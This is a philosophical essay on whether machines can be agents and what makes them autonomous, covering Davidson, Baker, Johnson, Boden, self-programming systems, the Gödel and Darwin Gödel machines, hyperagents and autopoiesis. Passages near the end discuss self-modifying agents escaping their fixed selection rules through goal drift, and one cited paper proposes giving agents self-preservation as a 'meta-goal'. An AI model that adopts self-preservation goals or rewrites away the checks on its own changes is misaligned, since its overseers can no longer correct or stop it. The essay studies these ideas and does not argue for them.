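He takes his account of intention from the philosopher Donald Davidson. According to Davidson, someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she meets three conditions. She has a pro-attitude towards the second thing, meaning a desire, value or other attitude that favours it. She believes that by doing the first she will do the second. And the attitude and the belief cause her action *in the right way*. The last condition excludes lucky accidents. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts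 it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, but he reaches England only by luck. None of the three conditions requires the agent to have first-person thoughts.

Baker could object that the belief brings the "I" back, since Smith has to believe that *he himself* will reach London. Berkich answers that a system can believe something *of* itself without thinking of itself as "I". It then only needs to represent itself, which does not take self-consciousness. Baker's amnesiac is a problem for this answer as it stands. The amnesiac believes that a certain man is rich but doesn't realize that he is that man, so the belief does not lead him to spend money. To guide action, a belief about oneself must also be connected to what one does, as the dot marking a robot's position on its internal map might be connected to its wheels. But such a connection doesn't obviously require self-consciousness,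 so Berkich can probably add one to this answer.

His other argument is weaker. He says that if Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it, the sabre-toothed tiger would catch him. But Castañeda treats intending as a disposition, and Baker says explicitly that a person can intend to reach a lecture on time without ever putting it into words, so Thog can have the disposition without first thinking the sentence.

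Berkich compares Baker's picture of programming to a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic disks. Each disk steered the car along a fixed route, so whoever cut the notches decided where it went. But a machine with sensors and suitable recognition routines can gain information that nobody put into it, as if the car had an echo-locator and a disk that notched itself when the car met an obstacle. A learning machine adjusts its own notches according to whether it is getting closer to its goal. Programs can also evolve, when copies with small random changes compete and the unsuccessful ones are eliminated. A person can obtain a working program this way without knowing how it works. Programs can even write other programs, partly from information they have gathered themselves. Berkich says that in a real sense such programs have no programmer. He also cites Turing's remark that the rules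 a machine changes in learning are not the permanent ones.

These examples refute the idea that a machine has only the information its programmer gave it. They don't close the gap Baker described, because a sensor only adds third-person information, and on her view no amount of that is enough. They also don't refute the second step of the reconstruction, because a learning program still transforms input by rules. Berkich also needs Davidson's account to show that information from the world can lead to an intention without requiring an "I".

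Berkich's working example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control told them where to go. Each rover then built a map of the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and chose one. This is closer to Davidson's model than to the toy car, although Berkich calls it intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

Much of the sceptical position survives. Berkich concedes that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and pro-attitudes at all, and he notes that Davidson himself did not credit even animals with beliefs. And if a rover had a pro-attitude towards its destination, such as the far side of a crater, that would be because somebody in mission control wanted pictures of it. Davidson's conditions do not restrict where a pro-attitude comes from, so a rover could satisfy them with ones derived from people. A sceptic who cares about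 derived agency will say that the conditions therefore miss the point.

### Baker's later view

Baker later moved closer to her critics' view. Berkich reports that she came to distinguish a *rudimentary* first-person perspective from a *robust* one. Infants and adult animals of other species have the rudimentary kind, which does not require a concept of oneself. Her example is a dog reasoning from its own point of view: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." For Baker, the rudimentary perspective is enough for minimal agency, but rational and moral agency require the robust perspective, which only persons have.

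The change is partly in vocabulary, since in 1981 Baker already allowed that dogs do things intentionally in some sense and denied only that they were full-fledged agents. But the new terms might also cover a robot, because a rover that plans a route from wherever it is looks more like the dog than the toy car. Berkich suggests this extension and does not attribute it to Baker. He also points out that she never explains how a creature gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one, although children ordinarily do so as they grow up.

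Her later work on artefacts matters more for the question of designers. She argued in 2008 that artefacts are no less real or complete as things than natural objects are, even though people make them for a purpose. She also expected the line between the two to blur, and cited computer programs that mutate and compete, rats that people steer through implanted electrodes, and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells. Someone who accepts this can still doubt a machine's agency because the machine lacks some ability, but not merely because somebody made it.

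### Johnson's triad

The philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks a machine's connection to its maker matters whatever one concludes about consciousness. In her 2006 paper *Computer systems*, she says computers have a kind of intentionality, meaning that they are ready to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine, for instance, is ready to turn typed words into a list of results. Its designers gave it this readiness, but it does nothing until a user types something. Anything a computer does therefore involves three kinds of intentionality, those of the designer, the system and the user.

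Johnson tests this view on a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. No one is operating the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the field contained something that explodes underfoot. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns which methods work best. After a while, neither designer nor user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson doesn't think this changes anything, because "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." People who release such a program are taking a risk, and they remain part of whatever it does.

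Johnson also denies that computers are moral agents, but for different reasons. She argues that they have no mental states and no intention to act that comes from freedom. Even if she were wrong about both, computers would still be connected to their designers and users.

The connection between people's intentions and what an artefact does is looser than it first appears. Their intentions help explain why the artefact was there and how it worked, but they need not have intended what it did, since nobody intended the child's death. This connection is enough for Johnson's main purpose, keeping people answerable. She worries that talk of independent machine agents would make technology seem to develop by itself and would hide design decisions that people could have made differently. But one party can be answerable for what another does. An employer may have to pay for the damage when a delivery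 driver hits a wall, even though the driver was the one driving.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, accepts much of this but objects to the word "autonomous". Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three kinds of agency that people might attribute to artefacts. The first is helping to cause an outcome together with human beings. The second is acting for somebody, as a trading program does when it buys shares for a client. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, treat computers as agents of this second kind. The third is autonomous agency, which has a moral sense and an engineering sense. Johnson and Noorman reserve the moral sense for humans but allow machines the engineering sense. Tollon accepts the first two kinds of agency but thinks both senses of the third cause trouble.

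The engineering sense relies on a sharp distinction between preparing a system and running it. But in practice, people take a running system back to fix errors, then run it again. How well it performs depends on both stages, so Tollon concludes that at the level of design, at least for now, no system is independent of human control. This conclusion seems hasty. A bus driver who goes back for retraining every spring still drives the bus in June, and a rover that receives a software update on Monday can still pick its own route on Tuesday. The repeated repairs show that people deserve much of the credit for what the system can do, but not that they are directing it while it runs.

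Tollon's objection to the moral sense is more persuasive. Johnson grounds human responsibility in a "mysterious" freedom that she considers incompatible with determinism, which makes a debate about machines depend on one of the most disputed questions in philosophy. She accepts that some computers may also be non-deterministic, but says nobody could know whether they are non-deterministic in the way humans are. Anyone who thinks people can be free in a deterministic world has no reason to accept this as the dividing line between humans and machines. Tollon also separates autonomy from responsibility. If an operator programs a drone with the wrong coordinates and it strikes civilians with nobody at the controls, the drone was autonomous in a weak sense, but the operator was at fault. Tollon expects that some machines will eventually set their own goals.

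### Whose goals?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa offers the version of the sceptical view that concedes most to machines. Popa grants that an AI system can be an agent in the minimal sense that it is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. It can even set sub-goals. But people set the higher goals these serve, so the system's goals depend on human agents.

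Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and suggests a helpline. It errs on that side because its designers wanted vulnerable people to seek help. Its internal workings will not explain this, because machine learning is often opaque even to experts. If the program later classifies a user as recovered too early, and he falls ill again, Popa counts this as a failure to do what the designers built it to do. He places responsibility with them, and perhaps with the doctors who approved its use.

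Animals are different, in Popa's view, because nobody set their goals of survival and reproduction. Even an artificial creature that could reproduce would do so for its makers' reasons, for example because breeding was cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

This view convincingly explains where the goals of most existing machines come from, but it is less clear whether it settles whose goals they are. A fox did not choose to want to survive any more than the garden robot chose to want green leaf. If the fox's goal is still its own, that could be because no other agent gave it the goal, in which case a robot made by lightning would own its goals too. It could also be because the fox itself dies if it fails. That reason concerns the fox as it is now, and it raises the question of whether a machine could have something similar at stake.

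Human goals and machine goals can also differ in content, as they do when the garden robot waters bindweed. The company's wish for a living garden explains how the robot came to pursue green leaf, but nobody there wants green leaf for its own sake. Popa can reply that the robot has failed by the standard its makers set, and that this standard is what matters for responsibility. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what people should answer for, and someone could accept it while holding that the robot is pursuing a bad goal of its own.

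### Made by someone, for something

Johnson writes that however independently future computers behave, they will be the products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. This is true of their existence, but the sceptic also needs to show that a thing which exists because of somebody's purpose can have no purposes except that person's. People are a counterexample. A couple may have a son so that somebody will take over the farm, and he may become a dentist instead. Many religious believers hold that God made human beings for a purpose and that human beings still act for themselves, and this view is consistent even if it is mistaken.

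A sceptic will answer that an engineer can choose what a robot pursues, whereas parents cannot choose what a child will want. That is a fair difference, but it changes the argument, which now rests on the designer having fixed the machine's ends rather than having made the machine. Designers can fix ends more or less firmly, so premise 2 of the argument about Ted would have to be that a machine's agency is merely derived if its designer fixed its ends and left it no way to revise them. This is much more plausible, but premise 4 would then have to be that every machine is designed this way, and nothing in the idea of a machine seems to guarantee that.

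It is also unclear how long a machine's purpose remains its designer's. Suppose the hospital cures Ted, and he no longer wants anyone shot. Wolf's android would change its behavior as soon as its operator had a change of heart, but R2D3 would go on shooting strangers against Ted's wishes, even though its agency is supposedly his. R2D3 is unlike an executor carrying out a dead man's will, though one could say that both carry out someone's *earlier* wishes. An executor understands what the will is for and can refuse the job if its terms turn out to be monstrous, whereas R2D3 can keep learning new faces but never reconsider whether strangers should be shot. A robot that could reconsider this would still have that ability even if Ted had built it.

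## Autonomy as self-modification

On the self-modification account, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it shapes the mechanisms that produce its own behaviour. Ted's robot, R2D3, can add faces to its database of friends, but it cannot alter the rule that it shoots everybody else. It therefore has a little autonomy about whom it shoots and none about whether to shoot, regardless of where the rule came from.

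### Boden's three dimensions

Boden proposed a version of this account to reconcile the intuitions about the puppet and the ant. She argued that autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions: how far a creature's own history shapes its responses, how far its controlling mechanisms arise within it, and how far it can inspect and change those mechanisms.

Wheeler explains that history matters because it gives agents individuality. Two agents with the same built-in equipment can come to respond differently to the same thing. For example, two garden robots from one production line might spend the summer on different soils, one on heavy clay and the other on sand. If both are then shown the same wilting fern, the robot from the clay leaves it alone, because wilting there usually meant too much water, while the robot from the sand waters it at once. The fern and the factory settings are the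 same, so only the robots' pasts explain the difference.

Boden uses a flock as an example of order that arises without anybody imposing it. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds called Boids. Each Boid keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours and moves towards the centre of the group around it. When the Boids meet an obstacle, the flock divides, flows round it and forms again, although none of the three rules is about a flock. Boden also describes experiments closer to the case of a single machine. Researchers used simulated evolution to develop the networks that controlled insect-like robots, which started with both eyes and whiskers. If the task did not require whiskers, a network might lose its connections to them, and the eyes might take over the spare units. If one eye was enough, the other could lose its connections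 too.

Emergence cannot be enough for autonomy, because slime moulds and some chemical reactions also organise themselves, as Wheeler points out. It is also the dimension in which Boden brings in the designer, by contrasting emergent behaviour with behaviour "deliberately prefigured in the design" of the creature. But the contrast does not need a designer. If lightning made a robot that used only one eye from the first moment, the robot's own activity would not have produced that arrangement, just as it would not have if engineers had designed it.

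Boden's third dimension of autonomy is the power to inspect and change one's own mechanisms. It includes conscious deliberation, which many people consider central to human autonomy. Someone who notices that she agrees to everything when she is tired, and resolves to answer invitations only in the morning, has changed how she makes decisions. Boden thought that the older kind of AI, with its explicit rules and plans, offered the best models of such reflection, because its researchers had studied problem-solving on several levels, and reflection involves one level working on another. A garden robot could do something similar if it kept a record of its planning rules, found that one of them regularly wasted water, and rewrote it. Genetic algorithms also let a system adapt itself, by evolving its rules through random variation and selection, but Boden notes that they imitate biological evolution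 rather than reflection.

### Whose plan?

Wheeler accepts that Boden has shown how a robust kind of autonomy could arise from pure mechanism, but he argues that she leaves out a further requirement. A fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience, and a machine could do well on all three dimensions without having such a plan. The garden robot might learn the habits of every bed, develop a control network that nobody foresaw and rewrite its own planning rules, while its only goal remained green leaf. Wheeler thinks that explaining what makes a plan the agent's own requires an account of the self, and perhaps of consciousness.

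He suggests starting with an easier question, whether a machine could respond to evidence by adding new pro-attitudes to the set that governs its behaviour. He cites Niker, Reiner and Felsen, who argue that human brains do this by Bayesian inference, a method for updating the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. AI researchers have used the method for decades. It suits beliefs well, but how it applies to desires and values is less obvious. The robot can collect evidence that ferns need water every third day. It is hard to see what measurement could make it more probable that ferns are worth keeping, unless the robot already had some other value that the measurement was relevant to.

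Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, makes the ability to revise goals part of the definition of strong autonomy. The paper describes three levels of machine. A reactive machine perceives, remembers, describes and moves, but without coherence. A weakly autonomous machine also weighs what it perceives and remembers to choose actions, but its goals come from outside. A strongly autonomous machine can restructure all of these functions, including evaluation, and so change its goals. Yamada insists that it must be able to rebuild its whole system of evaluation, not just adjust a few parameters. This is the power Wheeler wants a machine to have, but it does not answer his question about ownership, because a machine might rebuild its evaluations and still have no better claim to the new ones than to the old.

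### Programs that write programs

Nivel and Thórisson give a more technical definition in *Self-Programming*, using the example of a Mars rover that meets an alien. If the alien waved its tentacles in front of the cameras, people on Earth would notice, but the rover would carry on until engineers sent it new software. Nivel and Thórisson say that such a machine has only *behavioural* autonomy, because it selects and tunes goals and behaviours that people wrote into it. A machine with *structural* autonomy reconstructs its own motivations, goals and behaviours as its internal structure changes. A structurally autonomous rover would set itself a new mission to study the alien and develop the skills to carry it out.

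They define this kind of autonomy as self-programming. The machine consists of programs whose function is to produce or modify other programs. Planning then means writing a program that carries out a plan, and learning means modifying existing programs so that they work better. For this the machine needs models of its own programs, which describe what each one does, what it requires and when to run it. (The idea adapts Varela's theory of living systems that produce their own components.)

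Nivel built an early version called Ikon Flux, and in 2005 a system based on it, Loki, controlled the stage machinery for a play in Paris. Loki adjusted its reactions during rehearsals, as the actors and stagehands did, and ran for a total of 20 days with about 300,000 small pieces of code and data in memory. There was no formal evaluation, so the run shows mainly that such a system can work reliably under pressure. Nivel and Thórisson acknowledge that self-programming starts from a "bootstrap segment" they had to write by hand, which contains models, sample behaviours, programming skills and internal drives. They kept much of this segment, including the drives, out of the machine's reach.

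The idea that a machine can change its own rules may seem paradoxical. If a set of rules describes completely how a machine will behave, it must already cover whatever the machine does after learning, so the rules never change. Turing raised this puzzle in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and accepted that the complete rules stay the same. He answered that learning changes less ambitious rules, which have only an "ephemeral validity". He compared the case with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because a country can change its laws under a constitution that remains in force.

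The garden robot has both permanent and temporary rules. One permanent rule is to repeat whatever earned points. "Water the ferns every third day" is a temporary rule, which the permanent one produced and may later replace. In a self-programming machine, more of the rules are temporary because programs can rewrite the programs that do the rewriting, but the processor still executes every instruction in the same way. The machine's autonomy therefore depends on how much its permanent rules determine. The way a processor adds two numbers does not make the robot favour roses over moss, but a permanent rule that gives points for green leaf determines much of how it gardens.

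In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Suber (2002) also makes a constitutional comparison, likening beings who cannot revise their own deep structure to Canadians before 1982, who could amend their constitution only by asking the British Parliament. He thinks a machine that could read and revise its own code would gain genuine autonomy over its desires for the first time, constrained by little except its hardware and the limits of computation.

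### The Gödel machine

Computer scientists have designed machines with something like this power. The most thorough design is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

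The machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the world, by any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It works from a list of axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the initial software itself, and a utility function, which measures success. A typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the machine's present state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward it receives at time t, and T is the end of its life. E stands for the expected value, given what is known about how the environment behaves. In words, the machine tries to maximise the total reward it can expect from now on.

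The proof searcher produces pairs, each a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that running the rewrite now would lead to higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Once it finds a valid proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the software as it is includes the option of searching further, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching.

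A garden robot built on this plan could replace its watering program only after proving that the new one would earn more points over the rest of its working life, so it would need axioms about how soil dries. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and by Gödel's theorem some true statements will always lack a proof. Nivel and Thórisson object that, in practice, nobody can write a complete set of axioms for modern hardware and operating systems because they are too complicated and change too quickly.

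The utility function comes from outside the machine. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history and prospects, describes it as "arbitrary" and "user-defined". The machine can change almost anything about how it works, but it makes only changes that count as improvements under its current utility function. It might even destroy its own proof searcher if it had proved that this would bring more reward.

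### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is almost never possible to prove that a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Instead of requiring proof, their system follows five steps to make a change and measure the result.

1. A run begins with a single coding agent. This is a language model together with some Python code, which gives it instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
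2. The system chooses a parent from its archive of agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and those that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and proposes a new feature. It then writes the feature into its own code, which yields a new agent.
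4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents added an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the best SWE-bench agent and the original agent a newer language model, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent and the original 19.0, so the improvements did not depend on the model used in the run.

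Two comparisons suggest that self-modification contributed to these gains. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made further progress harder. In the full run, the best agent emerged even though two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents. But the agents could change only the code around the language model. The model, the benchmark, and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed.

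The procedure each agent followed to look for improvements was also fixed. That worked for coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code, but getting better at writing poetry would not have this effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does a task and the part that proposes changes, and it can edit both. Hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier system on coding, and also improved at other tasks. Their score for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, though part of the rise came from learning to give answers in the required format. In another task, they wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on making it walk, and then had to make it raise its body as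 high as possible. They mostly found rewards that made it jump.

The clearest sign that the hyperagents had become better *improvers* came from a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When the researchers transferred only the improving part, 50 rounds raised the score by 0.62, compared with a gain of 0.10 when they transferred only the task-solving part. Some hyperagents had also written their own tools to track performance and keep notes across generations.

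The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other systems related to the Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent, from 2025, changes its own tools while working on a task.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new language model, but they left this for later because it takes so much computing power. A language model that helped build its successor this way would shape another system's mechanisms and leave its own unchanged.

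### The rule that selects the changes

Each of these systems depends on something people designed to decide which changes to keep. The Gödel machine has its utility function, the Darwin Gödel Machine has its benchmark, and Loki had its drives. Boden describes a case in which a person made the selection. Karl Sims wrote a program that filled a screen with twenty images, nineteen of them random variations on the first. Sims or a visitor to his office clicked on the one they liked, and the program bred the next screenful from it. The program modified its own image-making rules and produced pictures that Sims often couldn't explain, but the selection reflected the taste of whoever was clicking. If Sims had automated the selection, he would have had to write a rule for it based on his own taste.

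Making the selecting rule modifiable seems only to move the problem, since something must then select among selecting rules. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make the same point about engineering, where adding another system to improve the improver leads to "an infinite regress of meta-levels". A hyperagent avoids some of this because its improver can edit itself. In the main experiments, however, it could not change how the system chose parents or scored results. The researchers say that keeping these parts fixed helps stability and safety, and they report only preliminary work on letting the system change how it chooses parents.

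A defender of the account can reply that people are in the same position. A teenager who rejects some of her parents' values judges them by standards she mostly got from her parents, her school and her friends, but she can later revise some of those standards too. The systems above have considerable autonomy over their methods but very little over what counts as success, because none of them can revise the standard it is scored by. The defender can count this against them.

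These agents are limited because they cannot revise the rule, just as the garden robot cannot revise its pursuit of green leaf. They would be equally limited if the tasks had ended up in the benchmark by accident.

A critic could object that a machine revising its selecting rule would have to judge the new rule by the old one, so the designer's standard would govern every later version. This is true of the Gödel machine, which accepts only changes that serve its present standard over the rest of its life, but it need not be true of every machine. Suber describes a process he calls "desire surfing", in which a machine that wants A revises its code to get A and, as a side effect, comes to want B. It then revises its code to get B and comes to want C. After enough steps it may want something it would have found abhorrent at the start. The designer's standard then explains only where the series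 began, but it is doubtful whether such a machine governs itself or merely drifts.

### Drift and viruses

Many things modify themselves without being autonomous in any interesting sense. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves, to evade antivirus programs. A learning system may drift far from its starting point as small errors build up. If autonomy increased with the amount of self-modification, a virus that rewrote itself often enough would be more autonomous than a person who thinks carefully before changing one bad habit.

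The virus is the easier case. Its rewriting changes how the code looks but not what it does, so it hardly changes, in the relevant sense, the mechanisms that produce the virus's behaviour. Malware that learned better ways of breaking into computers, like the program in Johnson's example, would be a stronger candidate. On this account, it can have some autonomy about its methods, as the garden robot does.

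Drift is harder to exclude, because a system can cause it while trying to improve itself. Suber thinks intelligent machines will probably be able to change their code precisely long before they understand what the changes will do. He imagines a machine that tries to cure its migraines but botches the operation, and afterwards keeps bringing on migraines even though it still finds them unbearable. He contrasts this with a machine that looks for the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better. Both machines changed what drives them, but only the second did so in response to something it had learned about what it was looking for, and Suber classes that change as learning.

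Boden's wording suggests this distinction, because her third dimension is about mechanisms that the creature can modify *selectively*, in the light of its general interests or the problem in front of it. So the account should count only changes that the system makes because of what it has found out, and that it could reverse if they turned out badly. This still leaves an awkward case, which Suber describes using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's desires, such as an alcoholic's wish not to want to drink. A machine with that wish could delete its craving. But if the craving were stronger than the wish, the machine might delete the wish instead, and the guilt with it. It would have modified itself deliberately and with full knowledge of the result. Suber says that such a machine diminishes its own freedom, which seems right. An account that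 measured only the machine's control over its own code would miss this.

Engineers prevent drift by keeping part of the system fixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the more open-ended self-improvement becomes, the harder it is to ensure that the process keeps improving rather than degenerating. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any new agent that has lost the ability to edit code, using a rule that the agents cannot change. The regress and drift therefore call for opposite designs. Letting the machine change the selection rule would give it more power over itself, but would also remove the check that kept its changes from going wrong. To have both more power and less drift, a machine would need not only permission to edit itself but also enough understanding of itself to check its own changes.

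### What is left of the self

A Gödel machine may replace its entire program at once if it proves that doing so would increase its expected utility. The old program selected the new one but no longer exists, and the new program had no part in the selection. It is therefore unclear whether anything in this process has governed itself rather than a successor.

The Darwin Gödel Machine raises the same doubt more plainly. When a parent agent writes a new feature, the parent remains unchanged in the archive and the new agent is a separate program. Strictly speaking, no agent in the run modified itself, although the line of agents changed a great deal. Live-SWE-Agent fits the term "self-modification" better, since the agent that changes the tools then uses them. Suber sharpens the doubt with a machine called Hal that tries out changes on a copy. If Hal 1.0 and Hal 1.1 each want to erase the other,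 each wants to force "Hal" to be a version that the other would rather not be. Neither has an obviously better claim to be the "self" that is modified.

The best reply is that a self can survive a lot of change if enough connects its earlier and later stages. People change most of their opinions between the ages of ten and fifty, but remain themselves because they remember some of what they used to think and can say why they gave it up. The hyperagents' notes provide a rudimentary form of this connection. One entry records that accuracy in judging papers had fallen to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent two generations earlier, and attributes the drop to an overcorrection in between. The next change was meant to repair the damage. A later version could thus learn from an earlier version's mistake, which it could not have done if each rewrite had erased the notes as well as the code.

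This reply commits the account to the view that self-modification adds to autonomy only up to a point. If autonomy needs a connection between stages, then a machine that rewrites everything at once is less autonomous than one that rewrites a good deal but keeps its memories and some of its standards for judging the result. The account must also specify what has to persist between stages, which the code alone doesn't determine. A country that lawfully replaces every article of its constitution still has people who must live under the new one, but a program that replaces itself leaves behind only a computer, which will run one program as well as another. As Nivel and Thórisson remark, death is no threat to a computer, so they gave their machine a mission to fulfil in place of an animal's need to stay alive.

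## Autonomy as self-maintenance

On the self-maintenance account, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own activity maintains the conditions it needs to exist. The account comes from biology and defines autonomy by how a system is organised. A living cell soon falls apart when its chemistry stops, whereas a computer is unharmed when a program running on it stops.

### A network that produces itself

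In the early 1970s Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that maintains its own boundary, as in Varela's definition of autonomy, and also produces its own components. The interactions among these components keep regenerating the network that produced them.

A bacterium is the usual example. Its chemical reactions turn nutrients into membrane material and into enzymes that speed up those same reactions. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue, so the reactions stop if it bursts. The membrane also decays if the reactions stop. A car factory, by contrast, makes parts for cars rather than for itself, and people have to build and repair it.

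Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, quote Maturana and Varela's definition of autonomy as "the condition of subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". The organisation is the pattern of processes, which stays the same while the molecules are replaced. Moreno and colleagues call autopoiesis an ahistorical concept because it concerns how the components interact, not how evolution brought them together. For the same reason, the definition does not mention designers. Maturana and Varela called organisms "autopoietic machines" because they wanted to explain living things without appealing to purposes.

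On this view, a system can maintain itself without being autonomous. If a small puff of air disturbs a candle flame, the flame heats up again and restores the upward flow of air that feeds it. Moreno and colleagues say that the flame merely reacts, whereas a cell acts selectively on its surroundings. For example, a cell pumps ions across its membrane against the direction in which they would drift, because otherwise water pressure would destroy it. The cell builds the machinery for this pumping, and can do so only because the pumping keeps it alive. Moreno and colleagues therefore hold that autonomy requires both *constitutive* processes, which produce the system, and *interactive* processes, which control its exchanges with the environment.

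Self-maintenance gives a system its own standard of proper working, which the independence account lacked. An ion pump has a function because the cell would die without it, so a leaking pump is faulty whether or not anybody designed it. If the garden robot maintained itself in this way, a valve that dripped on its battery would be faulty by the robot's own standard, while a worn valve that dripped on the roses would be faulty only by the company's standard.

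### Haselager's proposal

No garden robot makes its own parts, so none comes close to meeting Varela's definition. Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, asked for less than Varela. He wanted to narrow the gap between roboticists, who work on operational autonomy, and philosophers, who ask for full autonomy. He thought both had overlooked what makes a goal one's own.

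He answers that a system can own a goal it never chose, provided the goal matters to the system's own success or failure. A robot's goal meets this condition when it arises from the way the robot's body and control system continually work together to maintain homeostasis, keeping quantities such as energy or temperature within the limits the body needs. A robot that regulates its energy level is therefore pursuing its own goal, even though it is not free to ignore it.

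The body matters here because it gives failure physical consequences beyond a low score. A programmer can make a simulated battery last for ever by changing a number, but a real battery runs down as the wheels turn, regardless of the program, and then the robot can't move.

Haselager also thinks that designers can increase a robot's autonomy by withdrawing from the design, for instance by letting simulated evolution produce the controller, or both the controller and the body. But his criterion doesn't obviously support this. If a goal belongs to a robot because it keeps the robot's body stable, a hand-written controller should make the robot as autonomous as an evolved one, as long as it keeps the battery charged equally reliably. Evolution might fit a controller to a body more closely than an engineer could, but then the reason to use it would be the closer fit rather than the designer's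 absence.

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* begins with a similar objection, that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals they are. It proposes that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as organisms do.

### Would it matter that people had made it?

Moreno and colleagues think that no artificial system so far is alive. But they say that if people did create a truly autonomous system, its artificiality would be "somehow secondary" to its being alive. It would still be an extension of its makers, in the sense that they had changed the world by making it, but it would be hard to call it a mere product because it would be producing itself.

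A few pages later they seem to give the designer a larger role. They write that a system made "by strict design" can hardly be autonomous. If its actions don't reshape its identity, they argue, it isn't autonomous, and if they do, it is no longer the direct result of the design. They conclude that someone could make an autonomous system only indirectly, by setting up conditions from which it could develop.

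Suppose, however, that a chemist specified every molecule of a bacterium and assembled an exact copy. An hour later the copy is feeding, pumping ions and renewing its membrane. It fits Maturana and Varela's definition as well as the original does, although the chemist chose every detail of its starting state. The second half of the dilemma allows for this, since its claim is that the system outgrows its design, not that the design prevents autonomy. The remark about strict design is more convincing as advice on how to build such a system than as part of the definition of autonomy. On this account, the planned garden robot and its lightning-made twin would also either both be autonomous or both not.

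The imagined chemist has some basis in real research. Moreno and colleagues describe two lines of work in synthetic biology. One uses genetic engineering to strip existing cells down to the fewest genes they can live on, and the other tries to build simple self-maintaining systems from basic molecules.

### Measuring autonomy in bits

Varela's definition doesn't yield a number. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, tentatively proposed a measure that does. They take a system and its environment and define the system's autonomy as the conditional mutual information between its consecutive states, given the history of the environment. In symbols:

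A = I( S(t+1) ; S(t) | E(t), E(t−1), … )

Here S(t) and E(t) are the states of the system and the environment at time t. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an observer who already knows everything the environment has done, the measure is how much better she could predict the system's next state if she also learned its present state.

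The simplest version takes only the present state of the environment into account:

I(next state; present state | environment) = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | present state, environment)

H stands for uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. Three example systems can each be only 0 or 1, as can their environment, which changes at random.

| System | Uncertainty about the next state, given the environment | Uncertainty left when the present state is also known | Score |
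|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin, flipped at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A latch holding a random bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copy always takes the environment's previous value, so an observer who knows the environment can already predict the copy's next state. The coin is unpredictable, but knowing its present state doesn't help predict the next one. A latch is a circuit that keeps whatever bit it holds. If a coin toss set that bit at the start, an observer can't predict the latch's next state from the environment but can predict it exactly from the latch's present state. The latch therefore scores one bit, the maximum for a two-state system.

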